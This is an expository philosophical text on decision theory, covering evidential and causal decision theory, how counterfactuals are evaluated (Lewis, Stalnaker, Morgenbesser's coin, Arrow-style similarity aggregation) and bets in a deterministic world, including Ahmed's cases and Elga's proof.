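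Wells can answer that her expectation is accurate only because she follows EDT. Making everyone look would test the later choice directly. Followers of EDT would then average −$2,000 and followers of CDT $1,000, which seems even worse for EDT. But Ahmed would insist, as he did about the baseball bets, on comparing only players who have seen the same light, and among those the buyers are ahead by $333. The buyers also find the check more often, so they do better with better opportunities. The fee avoids this problem because players decide whether to pay it before anyone has seen the light, but that decision depends on what they expect to do afterwards.

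Weatherson thinks the objection proves too much. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers expect a full box and two-boxers expect an empty one, so if a difference in beliefs makes a comparison unfair, we can't compare their winnings either. This reply works against a strict rule like the one in an early draft of Gallow's dialogue, where Erica requires players to agree even about how likely they are to choose each option. It is less effective against a rule that requires them to agree only about what to expect given each option. One-boxers and two-boxers agree about that, whereas Eva expects −$2,000 if she looks and Casey expects $1,000. A defender of EDT can therefore keep the comparison in Newcomb's problem and reject Wells's, but only by saying that we must judge a theory one decision at a time, not by the results of following it over a whole game.

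The Frustrater's game from the previous section suggests how a case that reverses the result might work, since followers of CDT pass up a sure $40 and usually open an empty box. But that game equalises only the total in the boxes, whereas the coin in Wells's game gives every player the same chance of each possible content. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed argues that CDT also leads to guaranteed losses in some sequences of decisions. CDT ignores what a choice is evidence of while you are making it, but takes that evidence into account in your later decisions.

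Some opponents of EDT agree with Ahmed, against Wells, that Eva and Casey face different problems. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) are among them, and in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* they offer a case in which no later decision is at stake. Kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will torture John if it lands tails and release him if it lands heads. Before doing either, they show him two lights, one after the other, and erase his memory in between. Each light is either red or green, with a 90% chance of being red if the coin landed tails and a 10% chance if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. He is certain that he will decide the same way each time.

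If John doesn't pay, a red light means a 90% probability of torture. If he does pay, he is someone who sees more red lights, so each one is weaker evidence of tails, and the probability falls to about 87%. This figure is for a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, so that he never has the same experience twice. EDT therefore tells him to pay, as long as he cares much more about torture than about a dollar. Yet the kidnappers torture about 84% of the people who see red at least once, whether or not those people pay, so paying only makes them poorer. To defend paying, an evidential decision theorist would have to compare occasions of seeing red instead of people, which is hard to accept when the money saves nobody from torture.

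### Coins and signals

Ahmed's complaint doesn't apply to the signalling game, in which a demon tries to guess the result of a coin toss from the player's announcement. Followers of EDT average 42 in this game, while followers of Gallow's rule average 127. All the players say "Up" on heads, and they know this about themselves. They differ only in what they say on tails, and they make no decision after that, so Weatherson argues that different beliefs about themselves can't explain their different choices.

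A demon that expects "Down" on tails takes the announcement at face value, while one that expects "Up" on both results guesses at random whatever it hears. When the coin lands tails, the player's expected payoffs are therefore:

| | Demon expected "Up" on tails | Demon expected "Down" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Up" | 34 | 40 |
| Say "Down" | 22 | 44 |

With a reliable demon, EDT compares 34 with 44, while Gallow's loss rule in effect adds up each row, giving 74 for "Up" and 66 for "Down". Neither announcement is better in both columns, so causal decision theorists can disagree about which to make. Those who side with EDT in such cases, like Arntzenius and Gustafsson, would also average 42. The game therefore compares EDT with one family of causal theories, not with CDT as a whole.

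Whether it gives the players equal chances is another matter. The coin is fair to everyone, but the demon's prediction is not. Averaging over heads and tails gives:

| | Demon expects "Up" on tails | Demon expects "Down" on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "Up" | 127 | 40 |
| Say "Down" on tails | 121 | 42 |

Most of the gap between 127 and 42 comes from the prediction, which the player can't influence. Against a demon that expects "Up", a follower of EDT would average 121, only 6 less than the other player. Against the demon she usually meets, she does 2 better than she would by always saying "Up". Two-boxers excuse their lower winnings by pointing to a prediction they couldn't influence, and by that standard she has a good excuse too. Wells's game is better in this respect, because its prediction affects only the light. But Weatherson is targeting evidential decision theorists who reject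 the two-boxers' excuse and treat average winnings as decisive, not trying to refute EDT itself, and those theorists can't easily use the excuse here.

### A payoff that shouldn't matter

The 127 also depends heavily on the 400 that a player receives for saying "Up" on heads when the demon wrongly guesses tails. If that payoff is x instead, someone who always says "Up" averages (40 + x)/2 on heads and 34 on tails, or (108 + x)/4 over the whole game. A follower of EDT still averages 42, because the demon always guesses correctly when she says "Up" on heads. The two averages are equal when x is 60. If x is 50, the follower of EDT does better, averaging 42 compared with 39.5.

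Yet both theories give the same advice for any x above zero. So if average winnings decided between them, the right thing to say on tails could depend on a prize that is no longer available.

Weatherson traces this to EDT and Gallow's theory both being consequentialist, in a sense he takes from Peter Hammond. They evaluate a choice without regard to branches of the game that the player can no longer reach. Average winnings instead measure which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, so he concludes that they can't settle the dispute between these two theories. He also doesn't think the 127 is a reason to adopt Gallow's theory, whose followers end up poorer than EDT's in Newcomb's problem. He says that showing one theory earns more in a single game means little if another game has the opposite result.

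He leaves open whether the argument from riches could support a theory that takes unreachable branches into account. He counts FDT as such a theory and says he has separate objections to these theories, especially in cases where a generally reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

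## An untaken bet on a coin: ordering worlds by closeness

Suppose someone offers you a bet on a fair coin. If you accept, they toss the coin, and you win $10 on heads or lose $30 on tails. You decline, so they don't toss it. Would you have won if you had bet? In most of the games so far, whatever decided a player's winnings was already in place when the player chose. Here there was no toss, and if the result would have been pure chance, nothing in the past determines how the coin would have landed.

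David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed the two standard accounts of what makes a claim like "I would have won" true. Both use closeness, a possible world's similarity to the actual one. Girard and Triplett (2016), in *Ceteris paribus logic in counterfactual reasoning*, set out the conditions Lewis's order must meet. Of any two worlds, one is at least as close as the other. If v is at least as close as w, and w is at least as close as x, then v is at least as close as x. The actual world is closer to itself than any other world is, but other worlds may tie with each other.

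For Lewis, "if I had bet, I would have won" is true if some world in which you bet and win is closer to ours than every world in which you bet and don't win. The closest worlds in which you bet share our past until you accept. The coin lands heads in some of them and tails in others, and neither group is closer. So it is false that you would have won and also false that you would have lost.

Stalnaker assumes that there is always exactly one closest world in which you bet. This gives him conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either C would have been true if A had been, or C would have been false if A had been. But nothing about the untossed coin determines which world is closest. Stalnaker answers that several ways of picking the closest world are equally good. A claim is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate.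 "I would have won" is therefore indeterminate, but "Either I would have won or I would have lost" is true, because every way of picking a world makes one half of it true.

Closeness can't be ordinary resemblance on either account. In 1975 Kit Fine objected to Lewis that "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust" may well be true, even though a world where the button fails and life goes on is much more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war. Lewis replied by ranking what matters for closeness. The first priority is to avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature, the second is to make the region that exactly matches our world as big as possible, and the third is to avoid even small violations. Approximate resemblance, such as life going on roughly as it did in our world, counts for little or nothing. Girard and Triplett prefer to leave the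 order alone and add an explicit list of facts to hold fixed, such as that nothing miraculous stops the missile. This makes the assumption visible, but someone still has to choose which facts to list.

### When the weights add up to zero

Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, start from the idea that a person facing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each act. If we write A □→ O for "if I did A, O would result", their version of CDT gives an option the value

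U(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × u(O)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Now apply this to the coin before you have decided. If you accept Lewis's account, you are certain that "if I bet, I would win" and "if I bet, I would lose" are both false. Each has probability 0, so the bet is worth 0 × 10 + 0 × (−30) = 0. Declining is also worth 0, so the formula permits you to take a bet that loses $10 on average. Gallow has an even worse bet, which costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. You would lose either $99 or $100, yet the formula again gives 0. The weights in an average should add up to one, and here they add up to nothing.

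Stalnaker's account seems to help, because on every way of picking the closest world you would either win or lose. If you give each possibility a credence of one half, the $10 bet is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10, as it should be. John Hawthorne and others think it is a brute fact which world is closest, so on their view you can divide your credence over the candidates. But Stalnaker thinks there is no such fact, and Gallow points out that conditional excluded middle is then not enough for the formula. You can be certain that you would either win or lose while also being certain that neither "you would win" nor "you would lose" is determinately true. If your credence in each claim is your credence that it is true, both weights are zero again.

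You might instead calculate a bet's value separately for each way of picking a world. Gallow's bet is then worth −99 or −100, which is reason enough to refuse it. The first bet is worth +10 or −30, so you still need weights to combine the two values.

Lewis's own solution uses counterfactuals about chances. He denied that there is a fact about how the coin would have landed, but he thought there is a fact about what its chance of heads would have been. A dependency hypothesis can then be a list of counterfactuals, one for each option, stating the chances that would result. If you know the coin is fair, the chance of heads would be 0.5, and the bet is worth −10. Suppose instead that your credence is 0.6 that the coin is fair and 0.4 that it has heads on both sides. The bet is worth −10 in the first case and +10 in the second, so its expected value is 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 10 = −2, and you should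 decline.

This requires each option to have exactly one set of chances that it would produce. Lewis acknowledged that he was accepting a special case of conditional excluded middle, the principle he had rejected, and Gallow notes that Lewis had misgivings about it. The assumption might fail if, for example, the person offering the bet has a fair coin in one pocket and a double-headed coin in the other. There may be no fact about which coin they would have taken out, or even about the chance that they would have taken out each one.

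The most general repair is imaging, which Howard Sobel and James Joyce use in their versions of CDT. To image on an option, you take every world you think possible and move its probability to the closest worlds in which you take the option, dividing it among them if there are several. Worlds in which you already take the option keep their probability. In symbols,

P_A(C) = Σ P(W) × W_A(C)

where W_A(C) is the share of world W's probability that goes to worlds in which C is true. You then average the utilities of all the worlds, using the new probabilities as weights.

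Suppose you tend to bet when you have half-noticed something odd about the coin, so that your credences are:

| | The coin is fair | The coin has two heads |
|---|---|---|
| You bet | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| You decline | 0.5 | 0.1 |

To image on betting, you move the 0.5 to worlds in which you bet on a fair coin, split equally between heads and tails, and the 0.1 to worlds in which you bet on the double-headed coin. The fair coin still has a probability of 0.6 and the double-headed one 0.4, so the probability of heads is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The bet is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2.

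EDT conditions on your taking the bet, so it discards the worlds in which you decline and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The probability of the double-headed coin rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and the probability of heads rises to 0.875. The bet's expected value is 0.875 × 10 − 0.125 × 30 = +5, so EDT recommends taking it.

The difference reflects a general constraint, which Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, calls the key feature of imaging. If you are certain that a state is causally independent of your options, imaging does not change its probability. Where an option does have an effect, imaging and conditioning can move a probability in opposite directions. For example, conditioning on your owning a Rolex raises the probability that you are rich, while imaging on it lowers that probability because buying one would make you poorer.

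Imaging can also handle some unsettled chances. According to Gallow, Joyce requires only that the new probability lie within limits. Suppose you are 80% confident that the chance of heads would be 0.5 if you bet, and 20% confident that there is no fact about what the chance would be. Heads and tails must then each get a probability of at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the probability of heads is at most 0.6. The bet is worth between −14 and −6, so you should decline it. With better odds, the range could include zero, and the limits would no longer determine whether you should bet.

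### A coin that lands heads after you decline

Imaging kept the type of coin the same only because we assumed the closest worlds have the same type of coin. Sidney Morgenbesser's example tests assumptions like this one. Suppose the coin is already in the air when you decline the bet, the toss is indeterministic, and the coin lands heads. It seems obvious that if you had bet, you would have won. Phillips (2007), in *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, gives a second example, in which a man narrowly misses a plane that later crashes because of chance events. We assume the plane would still have crashed if he had been on board.

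Lewis's priorities do not clearly support these judgements. A world in which you bet and the coin lands tails can match our past exactly and break no laws. A world in which you bet and the coin lands heads also shares our coin's outcome, but it differs from ours in other ways, such as your being $10 richer. The extra resemblance is therefore only approximate. If approximate resemblance does not affect closeness, the two worlds are equally close to ours, and it is false that you would have won.

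To work out what would have happened if you had taken the bet, we usually hold fixed only what is causally independent of it. That includes how the coin landed but not whether your call was right. We can't hold fixed everything that happened after you declined, because your bank balance would have to stay the same. Nor can we just keep as many facts as possible. Suppose you call heads and the coin lands tails, and we ask what would have happened if you had called tails. You would have won if we keep how the coin landed, but keeping the fact that your call was wrong means the coin would have landed heads.

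Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* defends a reading of counterfactuals that works this way. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* applies it to the coin. Let B be 1 if you bet, H be 1 if the coin lands heads, and W be 1 if you win, so that W = B × H. In fact, B is 0 and H is 1. Changing B to 1 while leaving H alone makes W 1, so you would have won if you had bet.

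In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein reports a consensus that you would have won if you had bet, and a widespread belief that no plausible account of counterfactuals can give this verdict without mentioning causal independence. If that belief is right, explaining causation in terms of counterfactuals would be circular. Loewenstein responds by questioning the verdict. The circularity matters less to decision theorists who are willing to take causation for granted.

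They have a reason to want the verdict to be correct, because it makes Gibbard and Harper's formula work for ordinary bets. If the coin will be tossed whether or not you bet, and your bet does not affect the result, you would win by betting if and only if the coin will land heads. Your credence that you would win is then one half, the weights add up to one, and the bet is worth −10. The problem remains for a coin that nobody will toss unless you bet, because there is no result to hold fixed.

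*Letters from long ago* proposes building actual results into the chances. If you bet and the coin lands heads, the "centered" chance of heads given your bet is one, so the bet has a utility of 10 in that world. You don't know the result when you choose, so the bet's expected utility is still −10. The proposal rarely changes what an agent should do.

If closeness ignores causal independence, Gibbard and Harper's theory may not even recommend two-boxing. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, imagines a predictor who is right in every nearby world. In the closest world where you take one box, the predictor expected this and left you the million, while in the closest world where you take both, the closed box is empty. The formula therefore recommends one-boxing. Dorst concludes that counterfactuals sometimes fail to track causation.

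A causal decision theorist can answer that Dorst has picked the wrong worlds, because they differ in something the choice does not influence. Brian Skyrms avoided the problem by stipulating that the counterfactuals in his theory hold such things fixed, even if those in ordinary English don't always. This seems sensible, but closeness then no longer explains which worlds are comparable, because we first decide what to hold fixed and then choose an order of closeness to match.

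### Infinitely many coins

Michael Slote, who reported Morgenbesser's example in print in 1978, thought the natural verdict was a mistake. He said that if you had bet, the coin might have come up differently. *Tossing Morgenbesser's Coin* (Goodsell 2021) describes Dorothy Edgington's objection to this view. In her example, your rival wins a lottery against odds of a million to one, and you could have scratched your nose a moment earlier. Slote's view seems to imply that if you had, your rival would almost certainly have lost.

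Goodsell nevertheless thinks Slote was right to reject the verdict. Suppose infinitely many causally isolated coins all happen to land heads, and let c be one of them. A pattern is normal if it contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails. By Morgenbesser's reasoning, if all the coins except c had landed in a normal pattern, c would still have landed heads. But if all the coins, including c, had landed in a normal pattern, it seems c could equally well have landed tails.

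These two suppositions are true in exactly the same worlds, because adding one coin can't turn a finite number of heads or tails into an infinite one. On both Lewis's and Stalnaker's accounts, they must therefore have the same consequences. If c would have landed heads on one supposition, it would have landed heads on the other. But the same reasoning applies to every other coin, and the coins can't all land heads if infinitely many land tails. It would be arbitrary to make an exception for c. Goodsell concludes that we can't say how c would have landed, and that we should also give up the verdict on Morgenbesser's original coin.

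One could instead give up the principle that equivalent suppositions have the same consequences, as Fine does in response to a similar puzzle. A causal decision theorist might also accept Morgenbesser's reasoning only for suppositions that an agent takes one of its options, since nobody decides how infinitely many coins land. This restriction is unlikely to avoid the puzzle. Goodsell describes a computer that tosses infinitely many coins and prints "YES" if they land in a normal pattern. If it placed a bet on c instead of printing "YES", the supposition that it bets would raise the same puzzle.

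### Worlds that neither tie nor come first

Lewis also requires that any two worlds be comparable in closeness. Finkelstein, in *Space-time counterfactuals*, argues that relativity gives us a reason to drop this requirement. Suppose that worlds are closer the longer they match ours, and that three worlds first differ from ours at events A, B and C. All observers agree that B is later than A. But C is so far away that no signal could travel between it and A or B, so observers moving differently can disagree about whether C comes before or after each of those events. The B-world is closer than the A-world, but there is no reason to rank the C-world as closer or less close than either. It can't tie with both, because then the A-world and the B-world would also tie.

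The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of worlds unranked. Finkelstein notes that John Pollock had already suggested a partial order on very different grounds. Under such an order, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in every world where its "if" clause is true and no other such world is closer.

Boylan and Schultheis, in *How Strong is a Counterfactual?*, find a reason for partial orders in a simple dice game. Anyone who throws an odd number wins $10, and anyone who throws an even number loses $10. Alice and Carol throw odd, and Billy throws even. Boylan and Schultheis consider three alternatives to what happened:

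| World | Alice | Billy | Carol | Actual results it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | even | even | odd | Billy's and Carol's |
| w2 | odd | odd | odd | Alice's and Carol's |
| w3 | even | even | even | Billy's |

If Alice and Billy had thrown the same kind of number (odd or even), someone would still have won, because Carol would still have thrown odd. All three might then have thrown the same kind, since Billy might have thrown odd like the others. It seems to follow, and on Lewis's account does follow, that if all three had thrown the same kind, someone would still have won. But this conclusion seems wrong, because they might all have thrown even.

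The inference depends on ranking every pair of worlds. World w1 is closer than w3 because both keep Billy's result, but w1 also keeps Carol's. If w1 and w2 tie, w2 must also be closer than w3. It then follows that if all three people had thrown the same kind of number, they would all have thrown odd numbers. The inference fails if one world counts as closer than another only when it keeps every result the other keeps and at least one more. Neither w2 nor w3 is then closer than the other, because w2 keeps only Alice's and Carol's results and w3 keeps only Billy's.

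A defender of Lewis could instead count changed results. World w2 changes one and w3 changes two, so w2 is closer and someone would still have won. Another possible reply is that the last claim changes which worlds are relevant, by making us consider those in which Carol throws even. Boylan and Schultheis answer a reply of this kind from a rival theory. If those worlds were now relevant, it should sound right to add that if only Alice and Billy had matched, Carol might have thrown even after all, but it doesn't.

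Partial orders create a difficulty for imaging, which has to divide a world's probability when several worlds are unbeaten in closeness. With fair dice, the chances can determine the division, because three odd numbers are as likely as three even ones. But in a second case from Boylan and Schultheis, Alice, Billy and Carol each choose between two parties according to taste. Suppose you were considering a bet on which party they would attend if they all went to the same one. You could not work out how to weight the possibilities from the order of worlds.

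### Adding up similarities

Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, doubts that there is any useful order of overall similarity. Worlds can be similar in one respect and different in another, and the order is supposed to combine all of these comparisons. Morreau's argument uses a theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, it proves that no procedure for turning individual preferences into a social ranking meets certain conditions. If we replace the voters with respects of similarity and the candidates with worlds, the theorem applies to closeness. Kroedel and Huber (2013), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Arrow*, who discovered the connection independently of Morreau, state the conditions as follows:

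- If one world is closer than another in every respect, it is closer overall.
- How two worlds compare overall depends only on how those two compare in each respect, whatever other worlds there are.
- The method works for every possible combination of rankings in the separate respects.
- No respect is a dictator, meaning that a world closer in that respect is always closer overall.

With three or more worlds, no method of combining the rankings in each respect into one complete, consistent ranking can meet all four conditions. Majority voting among the respects can produce a cycle, as it did with the three voters who disagreed about candidates A, B and C. Ranking the respects by importance prevents cycles but makes the most important respect a dictator.

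Lewis's priorities look like a dictatorship of this kind, with avoiding large violations of law as the dictator. Kroedel and Huber reply that he meant them only for deterministic worlds and ordinary contexts, and that elsewhere he wrote of respects of similarity trading off against each other. Morreau uses Lewis's example of Caesar in Korea to show the problem with dictators. Suppose we agree that Caesar would have used the atom bomb, so that similarity in modern military knowledge matters most. If this respect is a dictator, the closest worlds contain a Caesar whose knowledge is completely modern. It would then be false that he would also have used some long-forgotten weapons, but someone could reasonably believe that he would have used both.

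Kroedel and Huber avoid the theorem's result by using more information than rankings provide. In their example, a department hires a candidate with one book and forty articles. Brenda has forty articles but no book, and Charlotte has a book but no articles. If the successful candidate had declined, Brenda would have got the job. In a second version, the successful candidate and Brenda have only two articles each, and Charlotte would have got the job instead. In both versions, Charlotte is closer to the successful candidate in books and Brenda is closer in articles. The rankings are the same, so no method that uses only rankings can give both answers.

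Adding up distances can place Brenda closer to the person hired in the first version and Charlotte closer in the second. If each missing article adds 1 to a candidate's distance and each missing book adds 10, Brenda is at 10 in both versions, while Charlotte is at 40 in the first and 2 in the second. Any whole-number weight for a book from 3 to 39 would give the same ordering.

Morreau also shows that the theorem still holds if we measure distances in each respect on a scale with an arbitrary zero and unit, as we do with temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Kroedel and Huber's method needs more than such scales because it requires a rate of exchange between books and articles. Morreau doubts that such rates usually exist. For example, if a person who resembles you gains a pound, there may be no set amount by which their temperature must move closer to yours to make up for it.

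Kroedel and Huber think that the question is hard only because the answer is vague. Cooling by one degree clearly would not make up for gaining 100 kilograms, but it is less clear whether it would make up for gaining one. They argue that if the two respects were incommensurable, the size of the changes shouldn't matter. This argument is persuasive where people have a rough sense of the trade-off, but the vagueness can still affect a choice. Suppose the successful candidate and Brenda have ten articles each. Weights from 3 to 9 make Brenda the next in line, and weights from 11 to 39 make it Charlotte. If the successful candidate were thinking of declining so that Brenda gets the job, they would want to know which range the weight falls in.

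We don't need any such weighing for the bets on coins if we can say which facts are independent of the bet and what the remaining chances are. Causal decision theorists may therefore need an ordering of worlds to do much less than Lewis required.

### How bad was it, if nothing settles the alternative?

Unsettled counterfactuals also cause trouble when we ask whether a past event was good or bad for someone. On a popular account, an event harms you to the extent that you would have been better off without it, and benefits you to the extent that you would have been worse off. *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value* (Pitcovski and Peet, 2022) describes a driver, Ruth, who plans to toss a coin at the next junction to choose between two roads. One probably leads to treasure and the other to kidnapping and enslavement. She dies before reaching the junction. If the rest of her life would have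 been worth 5 on one road and −5 on the other, there is no fact about whether her death harmed her.

Pitcovski and Peet can accept that result for Ruth, but if the laws of physics are chancy, the same result follows in almost every case. Suppose someone dies at 20, and in most of the closest worlds where they survive, the rest of their life is worth 2, 4 or 6. In one very improbable world, a quantum event damages their brain and leaves them in constant pain, so the rest of their life is worth −10. If that world is as close as the others, the value of the death is indeterminate between −6 and +10.

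The obvious remedies all give the strange worlds less influence. We could say that a single world is closest as a matter of brute fact, and that world will almost certainly be ordinary. We could consider only what happens in most of the closest worlds, or treat worlds with improbable and remarkable events as less close. Pitcovski and Peet argue that each remedy goes wrong when the actual world is itself strange.

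In their example, a person's life is going to have an overall value of −100. Then a process begins that would raise it to 150. An event E stops the process, but a freak quantum event that could not have happened without E adds 300, so the life ends up with a value of 200. Without E it would have been worth 150, so E benefits the person by 50. If E had not happened, the life would have been worth 150. Judged from that world, E would normally have led to a life worth −100, so its absence would have been a benefit of 250. E's absence therefore counts as a larger benefit than E, although the person is better off with E.

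Averaging over the chances would not remove the oddity, because it would still compare a lucky result with an ordinary alternative. Someone deciding beforehand whether to bring about E can compare roughly −100 with E to 150 without it, because neither option has had its lucky accident yet. They should therefore prevent E if they can. This makes Pitcovski and Peet's puzzle a greater threat to the account of harm than to decision theory. Pitcovski and Peet think rejecting the account may be the best response, but they know of no other account that can explain why death is bad for the person who dies.

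## Betting on the past: choices in a deterministic world

Causal decision theorists compare options by holding fixed whatever the choice does not influence, and the past and the laws of nature seem to be clear examples. But suppose the laws are deterministic, so that together with the complete state of the world at one time, they determine what happens at every other time. If you in fact order tea, then any world in which you order coffee must have a different past or break one of our laws.

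Gallow describes a conflict between four claims that all look true. Suppose the world is deterministic and you ordered tea. The first three claims are that if you had ordered coffee, no law would have been broken, the universe would have begun in the same way, and something would have been different. The fourth is that if two things would both have been true, so would anything that follows from them together. But it follows from the same beginning and the same unbroken laws that nothing is different and you still order tea, so at least one of the four claims must be false.

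David Lewis gave up the claim about the laws. On his account, the closest worlds in which you order coffee match ours until shortly before the choice, when a small miracle occurs, such as one extra neuron firing. It is a miracle only in the sense that it violates our laws, and afterwards events follow our laws again. Cian Dorr gives up the claim about the past instead. On his account, the closest worlds obey our laws throughout and differ from ours in microscopic details all the way back, while large-scale history stays much the same. Reasoning from a different present choice to a different past is called backtracking.

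Each account has odd consequences. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* repeats Dorr's example of Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career correctly defending a deterministic law. If Lewis is right, then if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, the law would have been false and Frank would have spent his career defending a mistake. If Dorr is right, ordering coffee would have required the universe to begin slightly differently. Neither oddity matters in ordinary decisions, because nobody cares about a stray neuron or the position of some particles long ago, but Arif Ahmed devised bets in which they do matter.

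### A bet that Suzie is certain to lose

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Ahmed imagines that Billy offers Suzie a choice between two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Billy then tells Suzie what P is. P is the proposition that the state of the world at a particular time in the distant past, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she will take Bet 2. Ahmed sets this time as Christmas Day, 10 million BC. Suzie is certain of determinism but does not know which bet the past has determined her to take.

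Nothing she does now can affect the world of ten million years ago, and P mentions only our actual laws, so whether P is true in some other possible world depends only on that world's past. If we hold the past fixed, as Lewis does, P is true whichever bet she takes or false whichever she takes. Let c be her credence in P. Then:

U(Bet 1) = 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

U(Bet 2) = c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

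Bet 1 is $9 better whatever c is, so CDT recommends it. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, then the past did not determine her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. She can work this out in advance, so EDT values Bet 1 at −1 and Bet 2 at +1, and recommends Bet 2.

Ahmed also redraws the table with different columns. In every world that a follower of Lewis would consider, Suzie's winnings depend on whether our laws hold for the next few minutes:

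| | Our laws hold | Our laws are broken |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | loses $1 | wins $10 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Seen this way, Bet 1 is a bet against the laws of nature, which Suzie is certain will hold. Her choice does not affect which of these columns is actual either, but now neither bet is better in both columns.

Ahmed argues that a causal decision theorist can't remove any outcomes from the first table, even though one could object that two of them can't happen. Suzie is certain that she won't take Bet 1 with P true or Bet 2 with P false, and without those cells, Bet 2 is plainly better. But before she decides, she gives some credence to P, and if P is true then, on CDT's reading of counterfactuals, she would win $10 by taking Bet 1, so a causal decision theorist has to give that possibility some weight.

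A two-boxer may think this is nothing new, since Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor also has an option that is better in both columns and reliably leaves people poorer. Ahmed replies, first, that many thoughtful people would take both boxes even against a perfect predictor, but everyone he has asked about Suzie, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", prefers Bet 2, including causal decision theorists. Second, plenty of sensible people believe in determinism, while hardly anyone believes in perfect predictors.

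He also offers a version for people who reject determinism. Suppose the laws are chancy, and some fact Q about the past holds for 20% of the people who take Bet 1 and 80% of those who take Bet 2. Bet 1 now wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 otherwise, while Bet 2 wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 otherwise. People who take Bet 1 lose 20 cents on average, and people who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents. CDT still recommends Bet 1, because it is $2 better whether or not Q is true. The original case is awkward for CDT because the loss is certain. This version seems less damaging, because it is Newcomb's problem with an 80% reliable predictor, and two-boxers already have an answer to that.

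### Betting on a theory you believe

In Ahmed's companion case, L is a deterministic theory that you think is probably true. You must affirm L or deny it, and you care only about saying something true, which is worth 1. Affirming seems obviously right, since your choice does not affect whether L is true.

On Lewis's account, however, L would be false if you made a different choice from the one it determines. Suppose your credence in L is 0.9 and you think you are equally likely to affirm or deny, whether L is true or false. Suppose also that if L is false, it would still be false whatever you did.

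| | Credence | If you affirmed | If you denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and you will affirm it | 0.45 | right | right |
| L is true and you will deny it | 0.45 | wrong | wrong |
| L is false | 0.10 | wrong | right |

In the first row, denying L would require a miracle that made L false, so your denial would be correct. In the second, affirming L would require such a miracle, so your affirmation would be false. Adding up the credences gives affirming a value of 0.45 and denying a value of 0.55, so CDT recommends denying a theory that you think is 90% likely. EDT values affirming at 0.9 and denying at 0.1.

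Dorr's backtracking account avoids both results. If we hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, L stays true whatever you say about it, and P is true if Suzie takes Bet 2 and false if she takes Bet 1. As Schwarz observes in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives the answers Ahmed wants. Ahmed replies that a theory that evaluates options by backtracking does not deserve to be called causal.

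The backtracking account also leads to the wrong choice in some bets. In an example from Gallow, you are certain that the universe began in state C. One bet pays $10 if it did and nothing otherwise, and the other pays $1 if it did and $11 otherwise. You should obviously take the first. Suppose you do, and win $10. According to the backtracking account, if you had taken the second, the universe would have begun differently and you would have won $11. Suppose instead that you take the second and win $1. If you had taken the first, the universe would have begun differently and you would have won nothing. The second bet looks $1 better in either case, so the formula ranks it higher. If we replace "the universe began in state C" with "there are no miracles", the same payoffs create a problem for Lewis's account.

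A defender of backtracking can say that nobody could be certain of the exact initial state of the universe, so we shouldn't trust our intuitions about someone who is. That is reasonable, but the argument is harder to make about the bet on the laws of nature, since physicists do become confident of theories.

### Elga's proof

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) proves that no way of supposing an act can avoid all these results and also give causal decision theorists everything else they would want. The proof covers every theory that values an option by averaging the values of possible worlds, weighted by their probability on the supposition that you take the option. These theories include EDT and the versions of CDT in Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Joyce.

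Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is more likely true than false. Let H say that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 was one from which, according to D, you would now raise your hand. You face one of two problems:

- In the bet on the laws, raising your hand affirms D and keeping it down denies D. You care only about being right.
- In Newcomb on the past, you would greatly like H to be true, and you would slightly prefer to keep your hand down. H plays the part of the million, and keeping your hand down plays the part of taking both boxes.

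Elga thinks causal decision theorists are under pressure to raise their hand in the bet on the laws and keep it down in Newcomb on the past. But no single way of supposing an act supports both choices.

We can't hold the probabilities of both D and H fixed across different acts. Say D has a probability of 0.9 whichever act you suppose. If you suppose that you raise your hand, H must have a probability of at least 0.9, because H is true in every world where D is true and you raise your hand. If you suppose that you keep your hand down, H can have a probability of at most 0.1, because H is false in every world where D is true and your hand stays down. So the probability of H has to change with the act you suppose.

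For the proof itself, write P_raise and P_down for your probabilities on the two suppositions. Then

P_raise(D) ≤ P_raise(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D)

The first step holds because, if you raise your hand and D is true, H is true as well. The last holds because, if your hand stays down and H is true, D must be false. The middle step comes from two-boxing. If raising your hand made H even slightly more probable than keeping it down, a large enough prize for H would outweigh the small bonus, and you would have to raise your hand. P_raise(D) is your probability of being right in the bet on the laws if you affirm D, and P_down(not D) is your probability of being right if you deny it, so affirming D can't give you a better chance of being right than denying it.

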